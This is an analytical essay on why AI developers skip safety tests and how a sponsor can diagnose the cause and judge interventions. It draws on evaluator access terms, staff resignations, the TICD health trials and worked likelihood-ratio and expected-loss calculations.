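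The reason for a skipped test is more likely to come up in staff conversations than in a training log, and OpenAI restricts assessors' access to those conversations. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says that only two of the assessors seem free to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects its relationships with assessors to deepen.

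Apollo may not publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a refusal or redaction limits its conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes these terms and welcomes the choice of partners, but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge. The right to report a refusal helps a sponsor because repeated refusals on the same subject would be a clue.

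At Anthropic, the main concern is independence. Under its own criteria, evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly. It also reports that a group of evaluators has argued against firms taking this work if they have other significant business with the company. Accenture may still do the job honestly, but it has more to lose from a critical report than a non-profit that funds its own work.

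Access may also achieve little if the findings have little influence on development decisions, a risk that Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) raises for embedded evaluations.

### What other readers can see, and why they may keep quiet

Staff usually notice first, because they know which tests they meant to run, but they also take the largest personal risk by saying so. In October, OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe OpenAI fired them for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Outsiders can't yet tell who is right, but the dismissals could discourage other staff either way. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak.

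SB 53 requires developers to set up internal channels for safety concerns and bans retaliation against covered employees who disclose catastrophic risks. An employee who wants to report that a team skipped a routine test may not know whether the law protects that report. A sponsor can make speaking up safer by asking for facts that many people know, such as the date of the last completed test, so that the answer doesn't reveal who gave it.

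Auditors can see internal records that index makers cannot, but only after a developer hires them and agrees on what they may examine. An auditor who wants the next contract has a reason to word a bad finding gently. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluation needs a viable business model and asked who would pay for it. One partial solution is for a funder to pay the auditor and let the developer dispute factual errors, but not the conclusion, before publication.

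Regulators can demand evidence that nobody else can get, but they often have to know what to ask for. California's lawsuit may eventually reveal internal documents about OpenAI's testing, but Bonta filed it four months after the Hugging Face attack, and court cases are slow. Officials may also be reluctant to conclude that a law they supported addresses the wrong cause.

The maintainers of a free tool may notice within a week that developers have stopped asking for help. That could mean the tool works well or that nobody uses it. A maintainer whose salary depends on the project is likely to prefer the first explanation.

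Index makers have less reason to hide a failure, because finding failures is part of their job. Their main weakness is timing. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its 2026 index on 3 June, about two weeks before the Medicare breach, and a company can change its practices before the next edition. But index makers can compare many companies at once and notice quiet changes to published frameworks.

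Funders may be the last to see that a project has failed, even though they can ask for evidence at any time. A programme officer who recommended a grant has to explain a bad result to the board, and the grantee knows this when it writes its report. Both can therefore have an incentive to describe attendance and downloads and leave actual use for next year, though many funders do want to learn what failed. The grantee has the best information about the project, but also the strongest reason to delay sharing it if a bad result could end its funding. A funder can reduce this problem by promising at the start not to withdraw the remaining money over an early negative result, provided that the grantee reports it within a set time.

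### Two resignations that point to different causes

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 7 September 2026. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Coxon wrote that Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first". In his account, they thought it was best to win because they believed no rival would act as responsibly. If he is right, more training for Anthropic's safety staff would have little effect, but a rule that slowed every company might help.

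Two current employees publicly supported parts of his account. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed about the danger, but his agreement doesn't show why companies take the risk. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that companies continue because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. He also said that researchers have no reliable way to align these systems, so developers may be skipping some safety measures because nobody knows how to do them.

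David Robinson resigned from OpenAI about a month later and blamed its culture. He had worked there for more than three years, led the drafting of its current safety framework, and overseen safety reports for 12 major launches. In an Atlantic essay that Financial Express summarises, he criticised the company for moving quickly from one launch to the next and strengthening safeguards after problems appeared. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear plants or airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Robinson wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague with experience of making aircraft or reactors safe.

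Hiring such people would be a sensible response to Robinson's diagnosis. It would help less if Coxon's explanation is right, because the new experts would probably ask for time that the company was unwilling to give them. G, the gap between uncontested and contested releases in the training example, should be large if racing is the main cause and small if culture is.

But Coxon and Robinson disagree less than it seems. Coxon wrote that OpenAI's staff had not fully absorbed what was at stake, which is close to Robinson's complaint about culture. Their disagreement may partly reflect a difference between the companies, with culture mattering more at OpenAI and racing more at Anthropic. Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's safety culture stronger than OpenAI's but thinks much of Anthropic does not share it, so culture could matter there too.

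OpenAI replied to Robinson that it does not let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds back models when necessary. Joshua Achiam, who works at OpenAI, called the core of Robinson's critique "substantial and correct" and said that practices that had worked a year earlier were no longer enough. Another OpenAI employee defended gradual release as the way the industry learned about the dangers. According to Nolan, executives at both companies have argued that safety and capability do not inherently conflict, because more powerful models usually follow users' intentions better. This argument does not address Coxon's point about racing, since a company can believe it and still launch too soon.

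Coxon and Robinson gave up their jobs, so they probably mean what they say, but they could still be wrong about the cause. People who resign in protest are not a random sample of staff, and employees who think the company is careful enough have little reason to write an essay about it. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter, a much broader group than those who had left. But the letter called for tools to slow automated AI development, so it does not show whether the signatories blamed culture, competition or something else.

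Each man also saw only part of a company. Robinson oversaw safety reports, so he was well placed to notice a hurried launch but may have known less about the commercial decisions that set its date. Coxon worked on training research and may not have seen how managers handled a failed safety test. Bonta also blames OpenAI's culture in his lawsuit, but a prosecutor has reasons to describe a company's faults as deep and lasting, so his claim adds little independent support until a court examines the evidence.

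Testimony of this kind usually arrives late. Both men spoke publicly only after about three years in the industry, although Robinson said stronger precautions were newly needed because models had become much more dangerous in the previous six months. A sponsor can ask for similar information earlier, through an outside organisation that surveys testers anonymously every three months. The organisation could ask testers which safety measure they had most recently wanted to use but hadn't, and what had stopped them. Answers about a particular release are easier to check against the logs than general opinions of the company's culture. Because each developer has only four testers, the organisation should combine the answers from all six developers before showing them to anyone.

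## Ruling out other explanations and deciding what to do

Suppose a sponsor has paid for a training course, but hardly anyone at the six developers runs the cyber tests, and testers at all six blame a lack of time in an anonymous survey. Both findings give the sponsor reason to doubt that a lack of skill was the obstacle. But testers could also be skipping the tests because the course taught too little, and busy people may blame a lack of time out of habit. The sponsor should check these explanations before dropping the course.

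### Explanations that look like a wrong diagnosis

| Other explanation | What would point to it | What would point back to a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Poor delivery: the tool's installer crashes | Few developers have a working copy, but most of those few use it | Developers with a working copy test no more releases than those without |
| Too small a dose: trainees get an hour's practice in a skill that takes a week to learn | Trainees with more practice test more releases | Extra practice improves exam results but not the number of releases tested |
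| Too little time: developers have only begun to plan | Each release comes closer to a completed test | Several releases pass and nobody assigns a tester |
| Bad measurement: developers run the test without reporting it | A spot check finds completed tests missing from the log | The spot check matches the log |
| Several causes at once: testers lack both a tool and the hours to run it | The tool and the hours together raise testing, though neither does alone | Extra hours alone raise testing as much as the hours and the tool together |
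| The next cause takes over: testers now start the test, but managers cut it short | Developers get further than before, then stop at the same later step | They stop where they always did |

To check the dose, the sponsor should choose at random which trainees get extra practice.

When developers skip a test for several reasons, the sponsor may address a real obstacle and still see almost no change. Suppose a completed test requires a working tool, a tester with free hours and a manager who will wait for the result. If these conditions hold independently for 20%, 50% and 20% of releases, developers complete the test for 2% of releases (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.2). A free tool that raises the share of releases with a working tool to 90% would raise the completion rate to 9%. Over 20 releases, the average number of completed tests would rise from 0.4 to 1.8, which a sponsor could easily miss.

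Persuading managers to wait for 90% of releases, without supplying the tool, would also raise completed tests to 9%. Doing both would raise them to about 40%. A sponsor who tried the tool, gave up on it, and then tried persuading managers could wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

The sponsor also needs to know what would have happened without the intervention. If testing stays level at developers that took the course but falls everywhere else, the course may have helped. If testing rises equally everywhere, something else probably caused the rise.

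### Five trials that began with a careful diagnosis

Even people who study the causes carefully can design an intervention that changes very little. The main evidence of how hard it is to diagnose the causes comes from Tailored Implementation for Chronic Diseases (TICD), a European research project that ran from 2011 to 2015. In *Tailored implementation for chronic diseases (TICD)*, Wensing, Oxman and colleagues (2011) compared the project's approach to a doctor making a diagnosis before choosing a treatment.

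Teams in five countries each worked on one problem in primary care, such as obesity in England or depression among older people in Norway. They used brainstorming, interviews, focus groups and a survey to list what stopped staff from following medical guidelines. At least two researchers then scored each cause for how much it seemed to matter and how easily a programme could change it. The teams chose strategies to address the most promising causes and tested them in randomised trials. *Process evaluation of five tailored programs* (Jäger, Steinhäuser and colleagues, 2016) reports that none of the five trials improved its main outcome.

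The English trial aimed to get general practices to offer weight-loss help to more of their overweight patients. The team had found that staff were unsure how to raise the subject or measure a patient's waist, lacked clear advice to give patients, and didn't know about local weight-loss services. A dietitian therefore gave each practice about an hour of training, along with model scripts, patient booklets and other materials. The team also supplied a list of local services. One person in each practice took charge of obesity care, and the researchers phoned that person about once a month.

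*Cluster randomised trial of a tailored intervention* (Goodfellow, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) compared 12 practices that received this package with 16 that didn't. Over nine months, the practices with the package offered help to 13.2% of their overweight or obese patients, and the others to 15.1%, a difference that chance could easily explain. But 11 staff members said in interviews that they felt more confident about managing obesity and liked the materials.

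This result rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. Given the comparison group's rate of 15.1%, the trial's 95% confidence interval implies a rate of about 9% to 20% with the package. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a rise from 46% to 60%, based on an earlier local study. But the true starting figure was about 7%, so they had misjudged the size of the problem and perhaps its cause.

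Goodfellow and colleagues considered several other explanations. Staff may not have recorded all the help they offered, but there was no obvious reason for this to differ between the two groups. It is harder to dismiss the possibility that one hour was too little to teach a difficult skill, or that nine months of follow-up was too short for new habits to form. A pilot might have revealed these weaknesses, but the researchers hadn't run one.

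They also suspected that they had missed the most important causes. General practices were under great pressure, and the package gave staff no extra time. Two of the 14 practices assigned to receive it withdrew before it began because they felt they couldn't spare time for the study. This was an early hint that lack of time might be the main obstacle, although time for a study isn't the same as time for patients. The trial can't show whether more training would have worked, because every practice with the package received roughly the same amount.

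In *The Tailored Implementation in Chronic Diseases (TICD) project*, Wensing (2017) lists ten possible reasons for the five disappointing results, including incomplete lists of causes, badly matched strategies, and improvements in the comparison groups. Wensing also observes that health professionals' agreement to take part was a poor indicator of whether they intended to change their practice.

These five trials are a small part of the evidence on tailored strategies, and the evidence as a whole looks better. *Tailored interventions to address determinants of practice* (McHugh, Riordan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 79 randomised trials. In the 23 that could be pooled for the main comparison, tailored strategies multiplied the odds of recommended practice by 1.49 relative to non-tailored ones (95% confidence interval 1.26 to 1.75). If 30% of staff would follow a guideline after a standard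 programme, about 39% would follow it after a tailored one. The reviewers call this a slight improvement and have only moderate confidence in it because results varied widely between trials.

Diagnosis therefore seems worth attempting, but the sponsor shouldn't expect it to be right every time. It may be harder at an AI developer than in a general practice. Wensing notes that managers have a limited role in small medical practices but may be crucial elsewhere. A sponsor who interviews only an AI developer's testers would miss the people who decide whether to delay a launch.

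### What people can say about their own reasons

After the TICD programmes, health professionals in four of the countries completed a survey about the 38 causes that the teams had targeted. At least two-thirds of respondents considered 29 of them relevant. A similar majority of those who had received the programmes thought the programmes had at least partly changed 36 of the 38. Yet on average only 47% reported using each strategy, and none of the trials improved its main outcome.

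The Dutch results are especially hard to reconcile because respondents said all seven targeted causes were relevant and had changed, but on average only 31% had used each strategy. All respondents had attended the training, so the training alone may have changed the causes. They may also have wanted to be polite about a programme they liked.

Training can also lead people to adopt the sponsor's view of the problem. In England, 9 of 13 respondents from practices with the package said that staff skill in raising the subject of weight was relevant, compared with 19 of 48 from other practices. Those with the package may have learned to see a lack of skill as the problem. But the groups were small, many people did not respond, and the German and Polish surveys showed the opposite pattern on average. Before a course begins, the sponsor should therefore ask people what stops them, and it should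 be cautious if they agree with its diagnosis afterwards.

The interviews worked better for listing causes than for ranking them. Professionals who had been through the programmes named 89 causes, of which the teams had already identified 70% but given priority to only 45%. The teams had set aside causes they thought they couldn't change, though Jäger and colleagues acknowledge that such causes may decide whether a programme succeeds. A sponsor with a training budget could make the same mistake by leaving launch dates off its list of causes because it thinks it can't change them.

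People may also have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their behaviour, according to evidence that Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. For instance, a person can be unaware that something they noticed affected what they did.

Nolan, Schultz and colleagues, in *Normative Social Influence is Underdetected*, tested this idea by asking 810 Californians why they saved energy at home. Respondents rated protecting the environment as the most important reason and other people's efforts as the least important. But the belief that their neighbours saved energy correlated most strongly with their own reported efforts (0.45), while the belief that saving energy protects the environment had a correlation of only 0.06.

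People who save energy may assume that their neighbours do too, so the survey alone can't show what caused what. But in a separate field experiment, telling people about others' efforts changed their behaviour more than giving them other reasons to save energy, though participants again rated this information as the least motivating. Companies aren't households, but a manager who says that rivals' launches don't affect testing could be mistaken in the same way.

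The sponsor should still ask developers, because they know things about their work that outsiders don't. It should ask about specific events, since a question like "What happened on the day you were due to run the test?" might turn up a meeting invitation or a revised launch plan. A general question like "Why doesn't your company test more?" encourages people to theorize.

Asking again after people have tried the measure may also help. Wensing and colleagues warn that people may need experience of a very innovative technology before anyone can identify the obstacles to it, and that new obstacles can appear along the way. A tester who has never used the tool may expect installation to be the main problem, then discover that nobody can interpret the results.

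### Experts disagree about the remedy

Even if the sponsor identifies the cause correctly, specialists may not agree on what to do about it. In *Choosing implementation strategies to address contextual barriers*, Waltz, Powell and colleagues (2019) gave 169 people, most of them self-described experts in implementation, a list of 73 strategies and asked them to choose up to seven that would best address each barrier they considered. The study covered 39 barriers, and an average of 26 people responded to each. Together, those respondents chose an average of 47 different strategies per barrier.

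According to the study's table of results, 21 barriers had at least one strategy that half or more of the respondents agreed on, and the other 18 had none. (One sentence in the paper reverses these figures.) Respondents agreed most readily when people lacked information, a barrier for which three strategies each won a majority. No strategy won a majority when leaders weren't involved, when other work took priority, or when competitors exerted little pressure to change.

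Those are close to some of the most likely obstacles at AI developers, so a sponsor shouldn't treat one adviser's remedy as the consensus of the field. But the study may overstate the disagreement, because respondents chose from a long list with overlapping items, and several strategies may work for the same barrier.

Waltz and colleagues think the disagreement arose partly because the descriptions didn't explain why each barrier existed. "Leaders aren't involved" could mean that they have never heard of the cyber test or that they consider it a waste of money. A briefing might help in the first case but not in the second. The sponsor should therefore find out why the obstacle exists before asking for advice, and give the adviser a recent example of it.

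### Weighing a result from twelve developers

A sponsor can often only partly rule out an explanation, so it needs a way to judge how much a result should change its mind. Suppose the foundation offers its free tool to twelve developers. If they skip testing because they lack a tool, as the foundation believes, it expects 60% of them to use it. If they skip testing because launch schedules leave no time, it expects 15%. After six months, two of the twelve use the tool.

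To compare the explanations, the foundation calculates how likely each makes this result. If the developers decide independently, the probability that two particular developers adopt and the other ten don't is:

- under the diagnosis, 0.60² × 0.40¹⁰ ≈ 0.0000377
- under the rival, 0.15² × 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.00443

There are 66 ways to choose two developers from twelve, but that number cancels out of the ratio because it is the same for both explanations. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a likelihood ratio of about 117 to 1 in favour of the rival explanation.

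But developers may not decide independently. They hire from one another, belong to the same industry groups and may wait for a leading company to move. Suppose the twelve really act as four blocs, and the two adopters make up one of them. The foundation then has only four independent decisions, one of them to adopt:

- under the diagnosis, 0.60 × 0.40³ ≈ 0.038
- under the rival, 0.15 × 0.85³ ≈ 0.092

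The ratio is now only about 2.4 to 1, so the foundation has learned much less from seeing the same two adopters among the same twelve companies.

How much this matters depends on how confident the foundation was in its diagnosis at the start. Suppose it was 80% confident, which is odds of 4 to 1. Dividing these odds by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds.

| | Independent developers | Four blocs |
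|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio for the rival | 117 to 1 | 2.4 to 1 |
| Confidence in the diagnosis before | 80% | 80% |
| Confidence in the diagnosis after | About 3% | About 63% |

The foundation will rarely know how many blocs there are, so it should try several plausible numbers. It can also ask developers when they decided and whom they consulted. If five developers turned the tool down in the week after the same industry meeting, counting them as five separate refusals would exaggerate the evidence.

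The predictions matter just as much. If the foundation had expected 40% take-up instead of 60%, the ratio for independent developers would have been only about 4.6 to 1. The foundation should therefore enter its figures and the reasons for them in the prediction table before launch.

### When poor delivery predicts the same result

The foundation has so far compared only two explanations. A third possibility is poor delivery, where developers do lack a tool but the installer works at only a quarter of them. If 60% of developers with a working copy use it, overall take-up will be 15% (0.25 × 0.60), exactly what the rival explanation predicts. The likelihood ratio between poor delivery and the rival is then 1 to 1, so overall take-up can't distinguish them.

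Suppose the foundation initially gave a 50% chance to a correct diagnosis with good delivery, 25% to a correct diagnosis with poor delivery, and 25% to the rival diagnosis. If developers act independently, seeing two out of twelve adopt lowers the first probability to under 1% and raises the other two to almost 50% each. The foundation can be fairly sure that something went wrong, but it can't tell whether to fix the installer or find testers more time.

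The foundation needs an observation that would differ between the two explanations, such as the number of developers with a working copy. The take-up funnel would already include this number if the foundation had recorded finished runs on practice models. About 25% of developers would have a working copy if poor delivery is the problem, but the figure might be 90% if the rival explanation is right and the installer works.

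If the foundation finds working copies at ten of the twelve developers, and installations succeed or fail independently, the result favours the rival explanation by several thousand to one. If the developers instead form four blocs whose installations succeed or fail together, and three blocs have working copies, the ratio is still about 6 to 1. The foundation can also look only at the ten developers with working copies. If they had lacked only a tool, about six should be using it, however badly the foundation treated the other two.

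A ratio of several thousand to one should make the foundation suspicious of its assumptions rather than certain of its answer. For example, a developer might have a working copy on a laptop that can't reach unreleased models. These calculations also cover only the explanations the foundation has thought of, so it should check whether any of them makes the full set of observations likely.

### When to wait, strengthen, add or change course

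| What the sponsor has found | What to do | What should end this approach |
|---|---|---|
| Developers have had no release to test, or have assigned people and set dates | Wait | The next release passes without a completed test |
| The assumed cause hasn't weakened because delivery was poor, or a larger dose produced more testing | Strengthen the intervention | The cause weakens and testing stays level |
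| Developers get further than before and stop at the same later step | Add an intervention for that step | They pass the step and still don't finish the test |
| The cause has weakened, developers have had several chances, the records are sound and testing is level | Change course | The new diagnosis fails its own predictions |

Waiting is the easiest choice to justify, since almost any programme might need more time. The sponsor should therefore set an end date for the wait in advance.

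A sponsor that adds a second intervention should write down which cause the new intervention addresses. Metz, Kainz and Boaz (2023), in *Intervening for sustainable change*, criticise the "kitchen sink" approach, in which people use many strategies without explaining which obstacle each should remove. If the foundation adds a newsletter, a prize and a second workshop when nobody has time to run the test, it will create more work and learn little. It should also keep the free tool while it tries to get testers more time, since removing the tool could bring back the original obstacle.

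Whether to change course depends on the cost of each mistake as well as the evidence. Let E be the loss from abandoning a correct diagnosis too early, and L the loss from continuing with a wrong one until the next decision date. If p is the probability that the diagnosis is wrong, changing course has the lower expected loss when

p × L > (1 − p) × E

which means that

p > E / (E + L)

Suppose abandoning a correct diagnosis would cost the foundation €600,000, because it would have to rebuild the project later, and continuing with a wrong one for six months would waste €200,000. The threshold is 600 / 800, or 75%. In the two-way comparison, the chance that the diagnosis is wrong is about 97% if the developers act independently, so the foundation should change course. If they act as four blocs, the chance is about 37%, so it should continue.

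The threshold for stopping falls if the foundation reviews the project less often. With two years until the next decision, continuing with a wrong diagnosis might waste €800,000, and the threshold would be about 43%. A funder that rarely reviews projects should stop on weaker evidence, though more frequent reviews would usually be better. The foundation should also include losses other than money. Persisting too long uses up developers' patience, and leaving too early may lead other funders to think a sound idea has failed.

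A cheap check can be better than either choice. When poor delivery and the rival explanation are about equally likely, continuing for six months has an expected loss of about €100,000 (0.5 × €200,000), so a check that settled the question would be worth up to that amount. If visiting all twelve developers to look for working copies costs €24,000, the foundation should probably do it before deciding.

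Evidence Action, a charity, faced this kind of decision with No Lean Season, a programme that helped poor rural workers in Bangladesh travel to find work when local jobs were scarce. GiveWell's *Conditional Subsidies for Seasonal Labor Migration in Northern Bangladesh* describes the programme's interest-free loans, which were about the price of a return bus journey and required someone in the household to migrate. Earlier research had found benefits, but a randomised trial in 2017 found no significant effect on migration, and therefore none on income or consumption.

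According to Apolitical, the charity suspected poor delivery, and its best hypothesis was that problems in calculating the number of loans had let local partners meet their targets too quickly without increasing migration. Evidence Action's *Exited Programs* explains that the charity decided to test the programme at scale again. In 2018 it had to end its relationship with its implementation partner for a separate reason. It then compared the cost of rebuilding with its other opportunities and closed the programme.

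Evidence Action never established whether the underlying idea was wrong. GiveWell counts four studies of such subsidies, two of which found a significant effect on migration. It was still reasonable for the charity to stop, because it had to decide where its next dollar would do the most good, and rebuilding had become expensive. A sponsor in the same position should record the idea as "unresolved" rather than "disproved", so that someone with a better partner can try again.

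### Small tests of one cause at a time

A sponsor can often avoid a large mistake by changing one condition at a few developers before changing it everywhere. If it supplies a better tool, pays for testers' time and persuades an executive to delay launches all in the same month, it won't be able to tell which of these led to a rise in testing. The simplest design is to give some developers the tool and pay for testers' time at others.

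But the earlier arithmetic shows why testing each change separately isn't enough. If developers need both a tool and time, each will appear to fail alone. The sponsor should therefore include a group that gets both. With twelve developers, it could assign three at random to each of these groups:

- the tool only
- paid testing time only
- both
- neither

Suppose all three developers with both start running the test before release and none of the other nine do. If the help made no difference and the same three would have started anyway, the chance that random assignment put exactly those three in the "both" group is 1 in 220, so this result would be strong evidence even with only twelve companies. A mixed result, such as two adopters with both and one with time only, would be much weaker evidence. The groups would also be harder to compare if developers copied one another.

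The sponsor can get more observations by varying the help between releases at the same developer. For each release, it could toss a coin to decide whether to pay for two extra days of a tester's time. If testers complete eight of ten tests with the extra days and two of ten without them, time is probably an important obstacle. This works well for help that stops when the payment stops, but badly for training, because testers keep the skill for later releases.

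It is harder to tell whether testers lack time or authority, because delaying a launch provides both. For some releases, the sponsor could have testers start three days earlier without changing who controls the launch date. For others, an executive could promise in writing to hold the launch for up to three days if the test is unfinished. If the early start is enough, testers needed time, but if they finish only when they have the promise, they probably needed someone with the authority to hold the launch.

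Fear of competitors is the hardest cause to test this way, because a rule for one developer leaves its rivals free to launch. The sponsor can compare releases that face competition with those that don't, but a direct test would require several rivals to accept the same condition from the same date. Even a one-month trial might be informative if every major competitor took part. If one important rival stayed out and the trial failed, the sponsor would learn little about what a rule for everyone would achieve.

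Wensing recommends monitoring causes while a programme is running, but notes that this conflicts with randomised trials, which need the intervention to stay much the same. A sponsor can reduce the conflict by changing the intervention only on dates set in advance and recording what each group received before each change. If it repairs the installer halfway through a six-month test, for example, it should count the results from each half separately, because failures with the broken version could otherwise hide the success of the repaired one.
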